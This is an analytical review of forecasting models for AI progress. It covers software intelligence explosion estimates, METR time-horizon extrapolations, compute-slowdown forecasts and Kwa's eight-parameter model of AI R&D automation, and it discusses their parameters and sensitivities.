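In the equation, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 30^0.3, or 2.8, times as fast. Making each of them think 30 times faster multiplies the pace by another 30^0.5, or 5.5, because the parallel penalty doesn't apply to thinking speed. Davidson and Houlden choose a median of 8, lower than most of the estimates, because weaker AI systems will probably have found many of the easy improvements before ASARA arrives.

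This choice strongly affects Forethought's results. Forethought assumes that software has supplied half of recent AI progress and compute the other half. If software improves eight times faster and compute stays fixed, one year brings as much overall progress as four years at the recent pace, even if software progress doesn't speed up any further.

### How r goes from 1.4 to 1.2

The median r starts from Epoch AI's estimate for vision and goes through five adjustments:

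| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Hardware stays at the same scale | 1.7 |
| Returns fall before ASARA arrives | 1.2 |

The capability adjustment doubles r. Davidson and Houlden estimate that if a company uses a twofold gain in training efficiency to train a better model, the better model is worth two doublings of the number of copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Using 1.7 and leaving the other adjustments unchanged would lower the final r to about 1.0, which is the threshold.

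The adjustment for hardware scale accounts for the possibility that researchers have found easy improvements each time larger machines became available, a source of progress that disappears when hardware is fixed. To estimate the size of this effect, Davidson and Houlden compare Epoch AI's nine-month halving time for vision with Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, measured at fixed performance. The last adjustment assumes that software efficiency improves by about three orders of magnitude by 2030 and that each order of magnitude lowers r by 0.17.

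The reduction for experiment compute, from 4 to 3, looks small given the simulation's own equation. If labour and compute have equal weight and have grown equally fast, stopping the growth of compute should halve r. The final figure would then be about 0.8, and progress would slow down from the start. Davidson and Houlden defend the smaller reduction by arguing that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Because these runs have grown along with the supply of chips, the number of such experiments a company can run hasn't risen, so past progress didn't depend on running more of them. But the same observation could mean that large experiments will severely limit AI researchers once labour is plentiful. Whitfill and Wu's alternative measure of compute represents this possibility.

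Davidson and Houlden also check their estimate by counting only reductions in the cost of running AI, which avoids putting a value on capability. This gives an r of 1 to 2, which they consider broadly consistent with 1.2. However, the check leaves out the last three adjustments in the table, which together cut r by 70%. If those adjustments applied here too, r would be only 0.3 to 0.6. The case for acceleration therefore depends heavily on how much improvements in AI capability add to research.

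### The distance to the ceiling

Davidson and Houlden assume that training ASARA takes 10²⁸ FLOP, while a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 years of learning. This suggests that AI training could become 4 OOMs more efficient before it matches human learning, and they widen the range to 2 to 6. They then estimate how far human learning itself is from the limit:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
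|---|---|
| More training data for a network the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between AIs | 3 to 10 times |

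The largest item comes from applying a scaling law for language models to the brain. The law implies that a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses should learn from far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may follow a different law.

Multiplying the table's low values gives about 4 OOMs, and multiplying the high ones gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs needed to match human learning gives a total of 6 to 16. By comparison, the largest measured gain in training efficiency they cite is about 2 OOMs in three years, for matching GPT-2. Even their low estimate of 6 OOMs of remaining room is higher than GATE's default of 4, counted from 2025.

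A commenter on Forethought's post asked why better learning algorithms should give a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million. Davidson replied that he had asked various people to guess the possible gains and had others review the results. He agreed that this estimate was "especially ungrounded" and that the true uncertainty about the ceiling was much wider than the simulation's range. He said a wider range would make very dramatic outcomes more probable. He still thought the paper offered evidence about the size of an explosion, partly because r could easily fall below 1 during 10 OOMs of progress, wherever the final limit is.

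### The results and what drives them

Davidson and Houlden express the results in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace:

| Progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress, about the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, would be a thousandfold increase. Davidson and Houlden roughly calculate that their simulation gives a 20% chance of progress faster than AI 2027's median forecast. They recommend taking at most one significant figure of any result seriously.

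The next table shows how much each input matters under their rule. With every input at its median, the first year brings 4.4 years of progress. Each row changes one input to its low or high value. A year of overall progress counts as eight doublings of software, since software doubles four times a year and accounts for half of overall progress.

| Input changed | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
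| Returns to software R&D (r) | 1.0 | 11 |
| Initial speed-up | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Distance to the ceiling | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| p | 4.3 | 4.5 |

r has the largest effect, followed by the initial speed-up. In the median case, progress accelerates only until software has improved by about 1.8 orders of magnitude, because r then falls below 1. The pace peaks at just under 11 times the recent rate, up from 8 times at the start. Most of the progress in this case comes from the initial speed-up.

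Reaching ten years of progress in one year requires a high r. At the median r of 1.2, no combination of the other three inputs within their ranges produces that much. When r is 3.6, software reaches the ceiling within the year, so the distance to the ceiling determines the amount of progress. Davidson's concession about the ceiling therefore affects the 18% figure much more than the 57% figure.

All these results depend on the Cobb-Douglas form. Three years of progress is 24 doublings of software, which multiplies AI labour by about 17 million in the simulation's units. Under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights and fixed compute, research effort then rises 4,100-fold. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.87, close to the AI Futures Model's median, it rises only about 60-fold. Davidson and Houlden call the choice of elasticity an important assumption, but their simulations don't vary it.

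### Training time and earlier automation

Davidson and Houlden also test a version in which training new models takes time. Each time the pace of software progress doubles, the company has to use one doubling of software to halve the length of its training runs. If software would otherwise have doubled five times before the pace doubled, it now has to double six times. This hardly changes the results. The chance of ten years of progress in one year is 19% with this adjustment and 17% in the comparison run without it.

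But this version allows training runs to become as short as necessary, so it doesn't test Ord's objection about a minimum generation time.

In another version, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before ASARA arrives. Because the simulation begins earlier, Davidson and Houlden raise the median r to 1.7 and add 3 OOMs to the distance to the ceiling. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one barely changes, from 56% to 59%, but the chance of fitting in ten years rises from 17% to 32%. They attribute the increase to the more aggressive inputs. The increase also shows how much the original result depends on assuming that returns will have fallen by the time AI does all the research.

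### Smarter researchers and extra copies

The simulation treats a more capable AI as equivalent to some number of extra copies. One reader objected that a few months into an intelligence explosion, a much smarter AI might make advances in a month that no number of ordinary researchers working in parallel could match. Many ideas that were almost impossible for all earlier researchers might also be easy for each new system. If so, past data on how quickly people run out of easy improvements would be little help in predicting how quickly such an AI would.

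Davidson agreed that most of the progress would probably come from greater capability rather than extra copies. The model estimates the value of a small increase in capability and extrapolates to larger ones. In his example, researchers one standard deviation more productive might be worth three times as many ordinary ones and speed up progress 1.5 times. The model then assumes that each further step of the same size also speeds up progress 1.5 times. Adding literal copies would eventually stop helping, but the model lets extra "copies" help without limit because most of them stand for higher capability. Davidson hopes that these two unrealistic assumptions roughly cancel out.

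This explains how the model can represent a researcher whom no crowd could replace, but it doesn't show that the value of each step stays constant beyond the human range. The AI Futures Model makes a similar assumption about research taste. If each step becomes more valuable, as the objection suggests, r should be higher. Davidson thinks this is plausible because no one competes with the most capable researcher for the ideas that only they can find.

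By contrast, another of his calculations suggested to him that he may have given capability too much weight. His median inputs imply that ten times as much effective training compute speeds up research fourfold, but he got only a 2.2-fold speedup when he estimated the same effect from AI 2027's survey of researchers and Greenblatt's estimate of how capability grows with compute. But he also doubted the lower figure, because together with his other assumptions it implied that doubling effective training compute would help less than running twice as many copies.

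## Forecasts that extrapolate task time horizons

The AI Futures Model uses time horizons only to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. A simpler kind of forecast extrapolates the horizon trend to the date when it reaches a target. Its inputs are a starting horizon, a target horizon and a doubling time, and it has no parameter for compute, research effort or software.

### From timed tasks to a date

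Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people between one second and 30 hours. One of the shortest is to identify which of four file names is a shell script. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies 30-fold by using graphics chips. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Each AI model tried each task about eight times.

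Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so Kwa and colleagues fit a curve for each model:

p = σ(a × (log H − log t))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, a is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals H, p is 50%, so H is the model's 50% time horizon. This horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the horizon over time gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. At an 80% success rate, horizons are four to six times shorter but double about as fast, every 204 days.

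The forecast is then

arrival date = date of the latest measurement + doublings remaining × doubling time

A working month of 167 hours is 6.5 doublings above o3's time horizon. At 207 days per doubling, the horizon would reach one month in 3.7 years, at the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues give a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031.

An error in the level of the horizon shifts the forecast date by a fixed amount. On a set of METR's own coding problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. Measuring horizons in maintainers' time would therefore make the forecast date 16 to 28 months later. The kind of task matters even more. METR (2026), a note on the method's limits, estimates that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, which is a lag of three to four years at the same doubling time.

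### Which years to extend

In January 2026, METR (2026) published a revised series, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The last two columns below extend each revised trend from Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon, released in November 2025, to horizons of one month and ten years of human work.

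| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks (days) | Doubling time, revised tasks (days) | One-month horizon | Ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 | 196.5 | July 2028 | April 2032 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 | 130.8 | September 2027 | February 2030 |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | February 2027 | October 2028 |

The choice of years moves the ten-year date by three and a half years. Part of the apparent speedup comes from the new tasks, which lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR did not retest models from before 2023, so its long-run figure combines old measurements with new ones.

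The most recent time horizon measurements are also the least certain. METR (2026) estimates that correcting for errors in the human task times might lower the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though it can't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%. Because this bias mainly affects the strongest models, it would also make the recent trend too steep. In May 2026, METR warned on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

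In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, used the trend to forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered her forecast much too conservative. But METR's estimate had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

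METR's further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, one-month tasks would be about seven months away. These figures apply to tasks with checkable answers. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

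### The software rate inside the trend

A forecaster who extends the line assumes that compute growth and algorithmic progress will together keep having the effect they had in the past. Software efficiency is therefore in the forecast, but without a number of its own. One way to make it visible is to suppose that the horizon is a power of effective compute:

H ∝ (C × S)^γ

As an illustration, let physical compute grow 4x a year and software efficiency 3x, so that effective compute grows 12x. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3x a year. The exponent γ is then log 3.3 ÷ log 12, or 0.48, and each doubling of the horizon takes 0.63 OOM of effective compute. The table shows what happens if compute growth drops to 1.5x a year immediately after November 2025:

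| Illustrative case | Compute growth | Software growth | Horizon doubles every | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past rates continue | 4x | 3x | 7 months | October 2028 |
| Compute slows, software doesn't | 1.5x | 3x | 12 months | September 2030 |
| Software slows in proportion | 1.5x | 1.4x | 24 months | October 2035 |

All three cases fit the same historical trend and diverge only if compute growth changes. The last two rows differ in whether the software trend is fixed or depends on research inputs.

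The forecast also depends on the assumed past rate of software progress. If software had improved only 1.5x a year while compute grew 4x, γ would be 0.66. The same compute slowdown would then lengthen the doubling time to more than 15 months, even if software progress continued at the same rate, because compute would account for a larger share of past progress.

The faster trend since 2024 is harder to explain this way. A horizon that doubles every 88.6 days grows about 17x a year. With γ at 0.48 and compute growing 4x a year, software efficiency would have to improve nearly 100x a year to produce that growth. It seems more likely that new training methods changed the relation between effective compute and the horizon, at least for the kinds of task METR uses. Anyone who extends the faster trend assumes that those methods will keep lengthening the horizon at the same rate.

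### A forecast that allows for slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive the case in which software slows in proportion. They use Jones's law with experiment compute as the only research input, so on a steady path software efficiency grows at λ/β times the rate of experiment compute. If experiment compute and training compute grow at the same rate, g_C, the horizon grows at

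g_H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g_C

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues can forecast without knowing γ or λ/β, because the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth already reflects both.

They apply this ratio to OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. In the resulting forecast, AI can complete one-month tasks at a 50% success rate in 2033, compared with 2029 under simple extrapolation. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. It is longer because the 80% horizon is shorter to begin with, so more of the remaining doublings fall in the years of slow compute growth.

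The formula assumes that software progress reaches its new rate immediately. Under Jones's law, with the illustrative rates above and no parallel penalty, software's growth rate takes about eight months to fall halfway to its new level. The forecast therefore slightly overstates the delay.

Whitfill and colleagues provide experimental evidence by comparing models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share their algorithms but differ in training compute, so the comparison isolates γ. If γ is constant, the log of the horizon should rise linearly with the log of compute, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explains 90.6% of the variation within families, and 94.9% after an adjustment for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. The estimated γ is 0.454, close to the illustrative 0.48, so ten times the compute gives a horizon about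 2.8 times as long.

The evidence is limited because Whitfill and colleagues inferred the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks and measured the Llama horizons less carefully than METR usually does. The line also flattens somewhat at the top. When they allow γ to fall as compute rises, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

Dividing horizon growth by the same γ and subtracting compute growth gives software progress of about 3.5x a year, in line with Ho and colleagues' estimate. Unlike theirs, this estimate includes improvements made after the main training run, but its 95% interval runs from 1.9x to 37x.

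### Does software progress slow down with compute?

The comparison of Llama and Qwen models tests how the time horizon responds to compute when algorithms stay the same. It can't show whether a company with fewer chips would discover better algorithms more slowly. In the illustration, that slower discovery doubles the delay from 12 months per doubling to 24.

Whitfill and colleagues test an alternative equation that includes human researchers, with a weight of 0.67 on labour and a λ/β of 0.95. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6x a year while compute growth halves, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%, so hiring makes little difference.

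AI labour could offset much of a slowdown in compute growth. If compute growth fell from 4x to 2x a year, its rate would halve on a logarithmic scale. With the same weights, research labour would then have to grow about 6.7x a year to keep the horizon on its old trend. If AI did the research and software efficiency still improved 3x a year, the same developer's AI labour would grow 6x a year, which would be nearly enough. Whitfill and colleagues say that their theory excludes a software intelligence explosion and applies only until one begins.

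METR's investigation of Anthropic provides a test of strict proportionality when progress speeds up. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause this, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Strict proportionality predicts no such acceleration unless experiment compute grew much faster than training compute.

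That exception may matter. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index covers easily verified tasks and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The finding still weakens the case for strict proportionality when AI contributes heavily to research. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a chip shortage, since a company can speed up while its compute grows at a constant rate and still depend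 on that growth.

### Growth faster than exponential

Lifland and Kokotajlo argue that the horizon must eventually become infinite, but their argument doesn't establish when it should start growing faster than exponentially. Exponential growth alone can take the horizon past any useful length.

There is some evidence that the trend is bending, with each doubling taking less time than the last. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was significantly above the long-run trend. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, sees two exponential trends, with a break in 2024 that he links to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. After a break of this kind, the new doubling time stays constant. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, starting from 88.6 days, the time horizon reaches ten years in August 2027, 14 months earlier than if the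 doubling time stayed at 88.6 days.

METR prefers the exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite on a specific date. That comparison predates most of the fast growth, so it is weak evidence about what has happened since. METR also rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown and because small differences in the early data would produce very different plateaus.

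Forecasts from late 2025 can be roughly checked against later results. If time horizons double every 88.6 days starting from Claude Opus 4.5, they reach about 49 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. If each doubling takes less time than the last, they reach about 67 hours. The reported time horizon was a working week, or roughly 40 hours, which is closer to the constant trend. However, METR had changed its tasks, and its measurements are too imprecise to rule out either forecast.

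Some earlier objections to the accelerating curve now look weaker. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. A reader replied that this was strong evidence against AI 2027's curve, which reached four hours by the end of that year. Naam's version of METR's chart shows Claude Mythos Preview reaching four hours in early 2026, so the curve was only a few months early.

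Naam's own objection is that horizons on real research are far shorter and have grown slowly. He estimates 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight. Fitting METR's logistic curve to the middle of these ranges gives a rough idea of the horizons:

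| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% figures are a long extrapolation from only two ranges of task length, but they suggest that Naam's slow growth and METR's fast growth needn't contradict each other. AI agents may succeed at many more hard tasks than before while remaining unreliable on short ones. If so, a forecaster who needs dependable automation can't assume that the two horizons double at the same pace, as METR's early data suggested.

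*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. A bend in the time horizon may therefore reflect the use of human hours as a yardstick rather than faster gains in ability. Forecasters can still predict the horizon itself, but a bend in it is weaker evidence that research is accelerating.

### When the bend stands in for software

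A forecaster can represent AI speeding up its own development without modelling software progress, by assuming that the time horizon grows faster than exponentially. If AI assistance makes software improve faster and faster, both effective compute and the horizon grow this way. But the horizon also does so if software improves at a constant rate and each doubling of the horizon needs less effective compute than the last.

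The next table uses the earlier illustration, with compute growing 4x a year and each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The third column shows the software growth needed if γ stays at 0.48. The last column shows how much effective compute each doubling must take if software growth instead stays at 3x.

| Doubling | Length (months) | Software growth, if AI speeds it up | Effective compute, if doublings get easier (OOMs) |
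|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 3.0x a year | 0.63 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0x | 0.57 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 5.4x | 0.51 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 7.6x | 0.46 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 11x | 0.41 |
| 6 | 4.1 | 17x | 0.37 |

Both explanations give the same dates as long as compute keeps growing 4x a year. If compute growth drops to 1.5x a year at the sixth doubling and software growth stays the same, that doubling takes 5.4 months under the first explanation and 6.8 months under the second. The gap could be much wider if software progress depends on compute.

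The reason time horizons might double faster and faster also matters when a forecaster models AI assistance separately. The timelines forecast for AI 2027 combined shrinking doubling times with an explicit speedup of R&D by AI. This is legitimate if doubling times shrink because longer tasks become easier for AI to master, but if they shrink because AI is already speeding up research, the forecast counts the same acceleration twice.

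## An eight-parameter model without time horizons

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and the dates it predicts depend heavily on how it extrapolates time horizons. To see which assumptions matter, Thomas Kwa built a version in about 15 hours that has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. He described it in a February note (METR, 2026). His version predicts when AI will be able to do 99% of the work in AI R&D.

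### The two equations

Software efficiency follows Jones's law:

dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

The share of AI R&D tasks that AI can do, f, depends on effective compute:

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E₅₀))

L is human labour and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ express how much research output rises with each. E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, v is how quickly automation rises with capability, and σ is the logistic function.

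In the first equation, people work only on tasks that AI can't do, so at 99% automation the same staff can put a hundred times as much labour into each remaining task. Kwa assumes that AI always does its own tasks fast enough not to delay the rest. Tasks can't substitute for one another, so extra AI output on automated tasks doesn't help. The AI Futures Model allows slight substitution, which would raise the hundredfold gain to about a thousandfold.

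The logistic curve in the second equation approaches 100% automation but never reaches it. Once AI does most of the work, each tenfold reduction in the share of work left for people requires 1/v orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, AI can eventually do all coding.

Kwa describes leaving out substitution and full automation as deliberately conservative. His Cobb-Douglas mix of labour and compute has no hard bottleneck, which makes the forecast earlier.

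| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5x a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Difficulty exponent (β) | 0.3 to 1 |
| Total returns to research inputs (α + ζ) | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's share of those returns | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Growth of human labour | 2x a year until 2029, then 1.1x |
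| Growth of compute | 2.6x a year until 2029, then slowing from 2x in 2030 to 1.25x in 2058 |

Kwa calls these values educated guesses, based on other models and on asking around. Each simulation draws its uncertain inputs independently.

Kwa starts from today's rate of software progress, set at 5x, and today's level of automation, rather than from time horizons. METR originally listed the 5x rate as a third conservative assumption because it replaced faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons, but removed that description the next day. The rate is well above Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 2.8x.

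### How much automation adds

At the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69. Raising automation from 40% to 99% cuts the share of tasks left for people from 60% to 1%, so effective labour rises 60-fold. But research output rises only by a factor of 60^0.21, or about 2.4. Compute growth of 2.6x a year raises research output by a factor of 2.6^0.69, or about 1.9, each year. Two years of compute growth therefore raise research output more than the move from 40% to 99% automation does.

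The following rough calculation puts every range at its midpoint, except that automation starts at 40%:

| Start of year | Tasks automated | Software efficiency (2026 = 1) | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 40% | 1 | 4.6x |
| 2027 | 61% | 4.6 | 4.3x |
| 2028 | 79% | 20 | 4.3x |
| 2029 | 90% | 84 | 3.6x |
| 2030 | 95% | 300 | 3.1x |
| 2031 | 97% | 930 | 2.8x |
| 2032 | 98% | 2,600 | 2.7x |

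Automation reaches 99% in late 2032. Software progress slows throughout, even though AI does a growing share of the research, because the difficulty of further gains rises faster than research output.

This agrees with the full simulations. In its summary, METR gives late 2032 as the median date for more than 99% automation and says that most simulations raise software efficiency between 1,000-fold and 10,000,000-fold by 2035. Its later list of observations instead gives mid-2032 for the median date and 100,000,000-fold for the upper end of the efficiency range. Both passages put research output in 2035 at 300 to 3,000 times its present level. In the midpoint case, output rises about 600-fold, which is roughly the product of 110 from compute growth, 3 from automation and 1.7 from hiring.

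### What moves the date

METR's sensitivity analysis finds that β and 1/v matter most and that the other parameters have modest effects. Changing one input at a time in the midpoint case gives a rough idea of the sizes:

| Input changed | Date of 99% automation at the low value | At the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Slowness of automation (1.5 or 4.2) | late 2028 | late 2037 |
| Difficulty exponent (0.3 or 1) | end of 2029 | early 2035 |
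| Share automated in January 2026 (25% or 50%) | spring 2034 | early 2032 |
| Labour's share of returns (0.12 or 0.35) | late 2032 | late 2032 |

Automation speed matters so much because it determines how much effective compute must grow. Going from 40% to 99% automation takes 3.3 OOMs of effective compute if 1/v is 1.5, but 9.1 if it is 4.2. The note also cites David Rein, who would start the range for 1/v at 2.1 instead of 1.5. The resulting midpoint would delay the date by about a year.

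β matters because its effect builds up with every gain. By the time software efficiency has risen 1,000-fold, a β of 0.3 has made further progress 8 times harder, and a β of 1 has made it 1,000 times harder.

Labour's share has little effect on the date, with less than three months between the two dates in the last row, because labour and compute grow by similar amounts. By late 2032 in the midpoint case, hiring and automation together have raised effective labour about 700-fold, while compute has grown about 250-fold. Labour's share would matter more if one of these inputs stopped growing.

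The 5x starting rate doesn't matter much either. If software efficiency initially grows 3x a year and everything else stays the same, the midpoint date is only about five months later, in spring 2033. With β at 0.65, the growth of labour and compute can support more than 3x a year at first, so software progress speeds up and makes up much of the difference. On a fixed trend, the slower rate would continue and the delay would be much longer.

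But this understates the importance of the rate, because the measured rate is also evidence about β. If software progress has recently been steady and inputs have grown as Kwa assumes, β is about 0.55 at 5x a year and about 0.8 at 3x. Using these pairs gives early 2032 and spring 2034, a difference of two years. Kwa draws the rate and β independently, so some draws combine software efficiency growing 5x a year with a β so high that growth must immediately start to fall.

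### Why software progress can't sustain itself

The logistic curve determines how much extra labour the company gets from better software. It implies that

1 ÷ (1 − f) = 1 + (C × S ÷ E₅₀)^v

Once AI does most of the tasks, effective labour is therefore roughly proportional to effective compute raised to the power v. At the midpoint, a tenfold gain in software efficiency raises effective labour about 2.2-fold and research output about 1.2-fold, but makes the next gain 4.5 times harder to find.

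With compute fixed, software progress can accelerate at high levels of automation only if α × v is larger than β. The most favourable values in Kwa's ranges give an α × v of 0.23, which is below the lowest β of 0.3, so no simulation can produce a software intelligence explosion.

The date therefore depends heavily on compute. If compute growth fell to 1.5x a year in 2029, the midpoint case would reach 99% automation in the second half of 2034, less than two years later than it otherwise would. If compute stopped growing, automation would be at about 96% in 2035 and would take decades more to reach 99%.

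Cunningham and colleagues also estimate that the feedback loops in AI research are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening. In Kwa's model, AI could still automate nearly all AI research in the early 2030s without loops that strong, as long as developers keep adding chips.

### Newer evidence on the starting point

Kwa's range of 25% to 50% for current automation corresponds to having 1.33 to 2 times as many researchers. In July, Kwa (2026) estimated the speedup at Anthropic from its code output. The company had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI doesn't help with anything else, a Cobb-Douglas mix of coding and other work gives an overall speedup of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

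The overall speedup hardly depends on how easily coding and other work substitute for each other, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities of substitution between 0.5 and 2. If they are complements, researchers move time away from coding, so AI must have made coding much faster to produce eight times as much code. If they are substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, so a smaller coding speedup is enough. Assuming AI helps less with high-stakes code lowers the overall speedup to between 2.3 and 2.7, and Kwa settles on about 2.5.

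That figure means that each researcher works 2.5 times faster, whereas the February model counts extra researchers. With the AI Futures Model's parallel penalty of about 0.5, making every researcher 2.5 times faster is equivalent to having about 6 (2.5²) times as many. That corresponds to 84% automation, which the midpoint case doesn't reach until spring 2028. Starting from 84% in mid-2026 and leaving the other inputs unchanged would bring 99% automation forward by about three years, to around the end of 2029.

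Lines of code are a weak basis for such a large revision. AI may write longer code for the same job, and researchers may ask for programs that were never worth writing by hand. Nate Rush, a METR colleague who commented on a draft, suggests that Anthropic's real increase in code might be closer to 2.5-fold. With that figure, the same conversion gives 60% automation, only about half a year ahead of the midpoint case.

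### Superhuman AI researchers before 2036?

Based on his experiments with this and related models, Kwa thinks any reasonable timelines model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it down. By a wall he means that growth in compute and human labour slows in about 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and developers run out of new ways to turn resources into performance. He points out that developers have already scaled up several stages of training and use, and that one or two more might be enough.

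Kwa concludes that only a high β combined with slow automation would delay the date beyond 2036, but his sensitivity analysis supports this only weakly. The median date is 2034 when β is 0.9, but 2036 or later when 1/v is above 3.6, and his range for 1/v extends to 4.2. Slow automation is therefore enough to produce a late date without a high β.

The model also can't directly give a date for a superhuman AI researcher, because such a system would leave no necessary work for people, but f never reaches 100%. It doesn't represent research taste separately either. Automating the last 1% of tasks could take much longer than the curve suggests if those tasks consist of choosing what to investigate, or less time if AI's research taste improves quickly.

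Most of the variations Kwa tried share the structure of the AI Futures Model, so their agreement is limited evidence about reasonable models in general. Even that model gives some probability to later dates. In AI Futures Project's August update, Halstead's version gave a nearly 90% probability of an automated coder by January 2035, which Halstead considered overconfident and lowered to 80%. Some of the remaining 20% may reflect walls of the kind Kwa excludes, but an automated coder is also an easier milestone than a superhuman researcher.

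Economists' models of automation can predict much slower growth. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey describes one by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which the tasks that are hardest to automate hold back the rest. In that model, output is only about 4% higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. The model covers the whole economy, and AI research may be much easier to automate, so it doesn't directly contradict Kwa's. But Kwa's model also assumes that automated tasks can't replace the remaining ones. His date is early because he expects those remaining tasks to shrink quickly, and the rate at which they shrink is the input with the least data behind it.

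Kwa would have liked to test the model on data from before 2026, but considers this infeasible because AI had automated little research before 2025. A limited check is still possible by comparing what the model implies for early 2025 with a study from that period. If AI could do 40% of tasks in January 2026 and effective compute had grown 13-fold over the previous year, the midpoint curve implies 21% automation in January 2025, equivalent to 27% more researchers. In METR's controlled study of experienced open-source developers in early 2025, AI slowed them down by about 20%, though they believed it had sped them up. Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to inexperience with AI tools.

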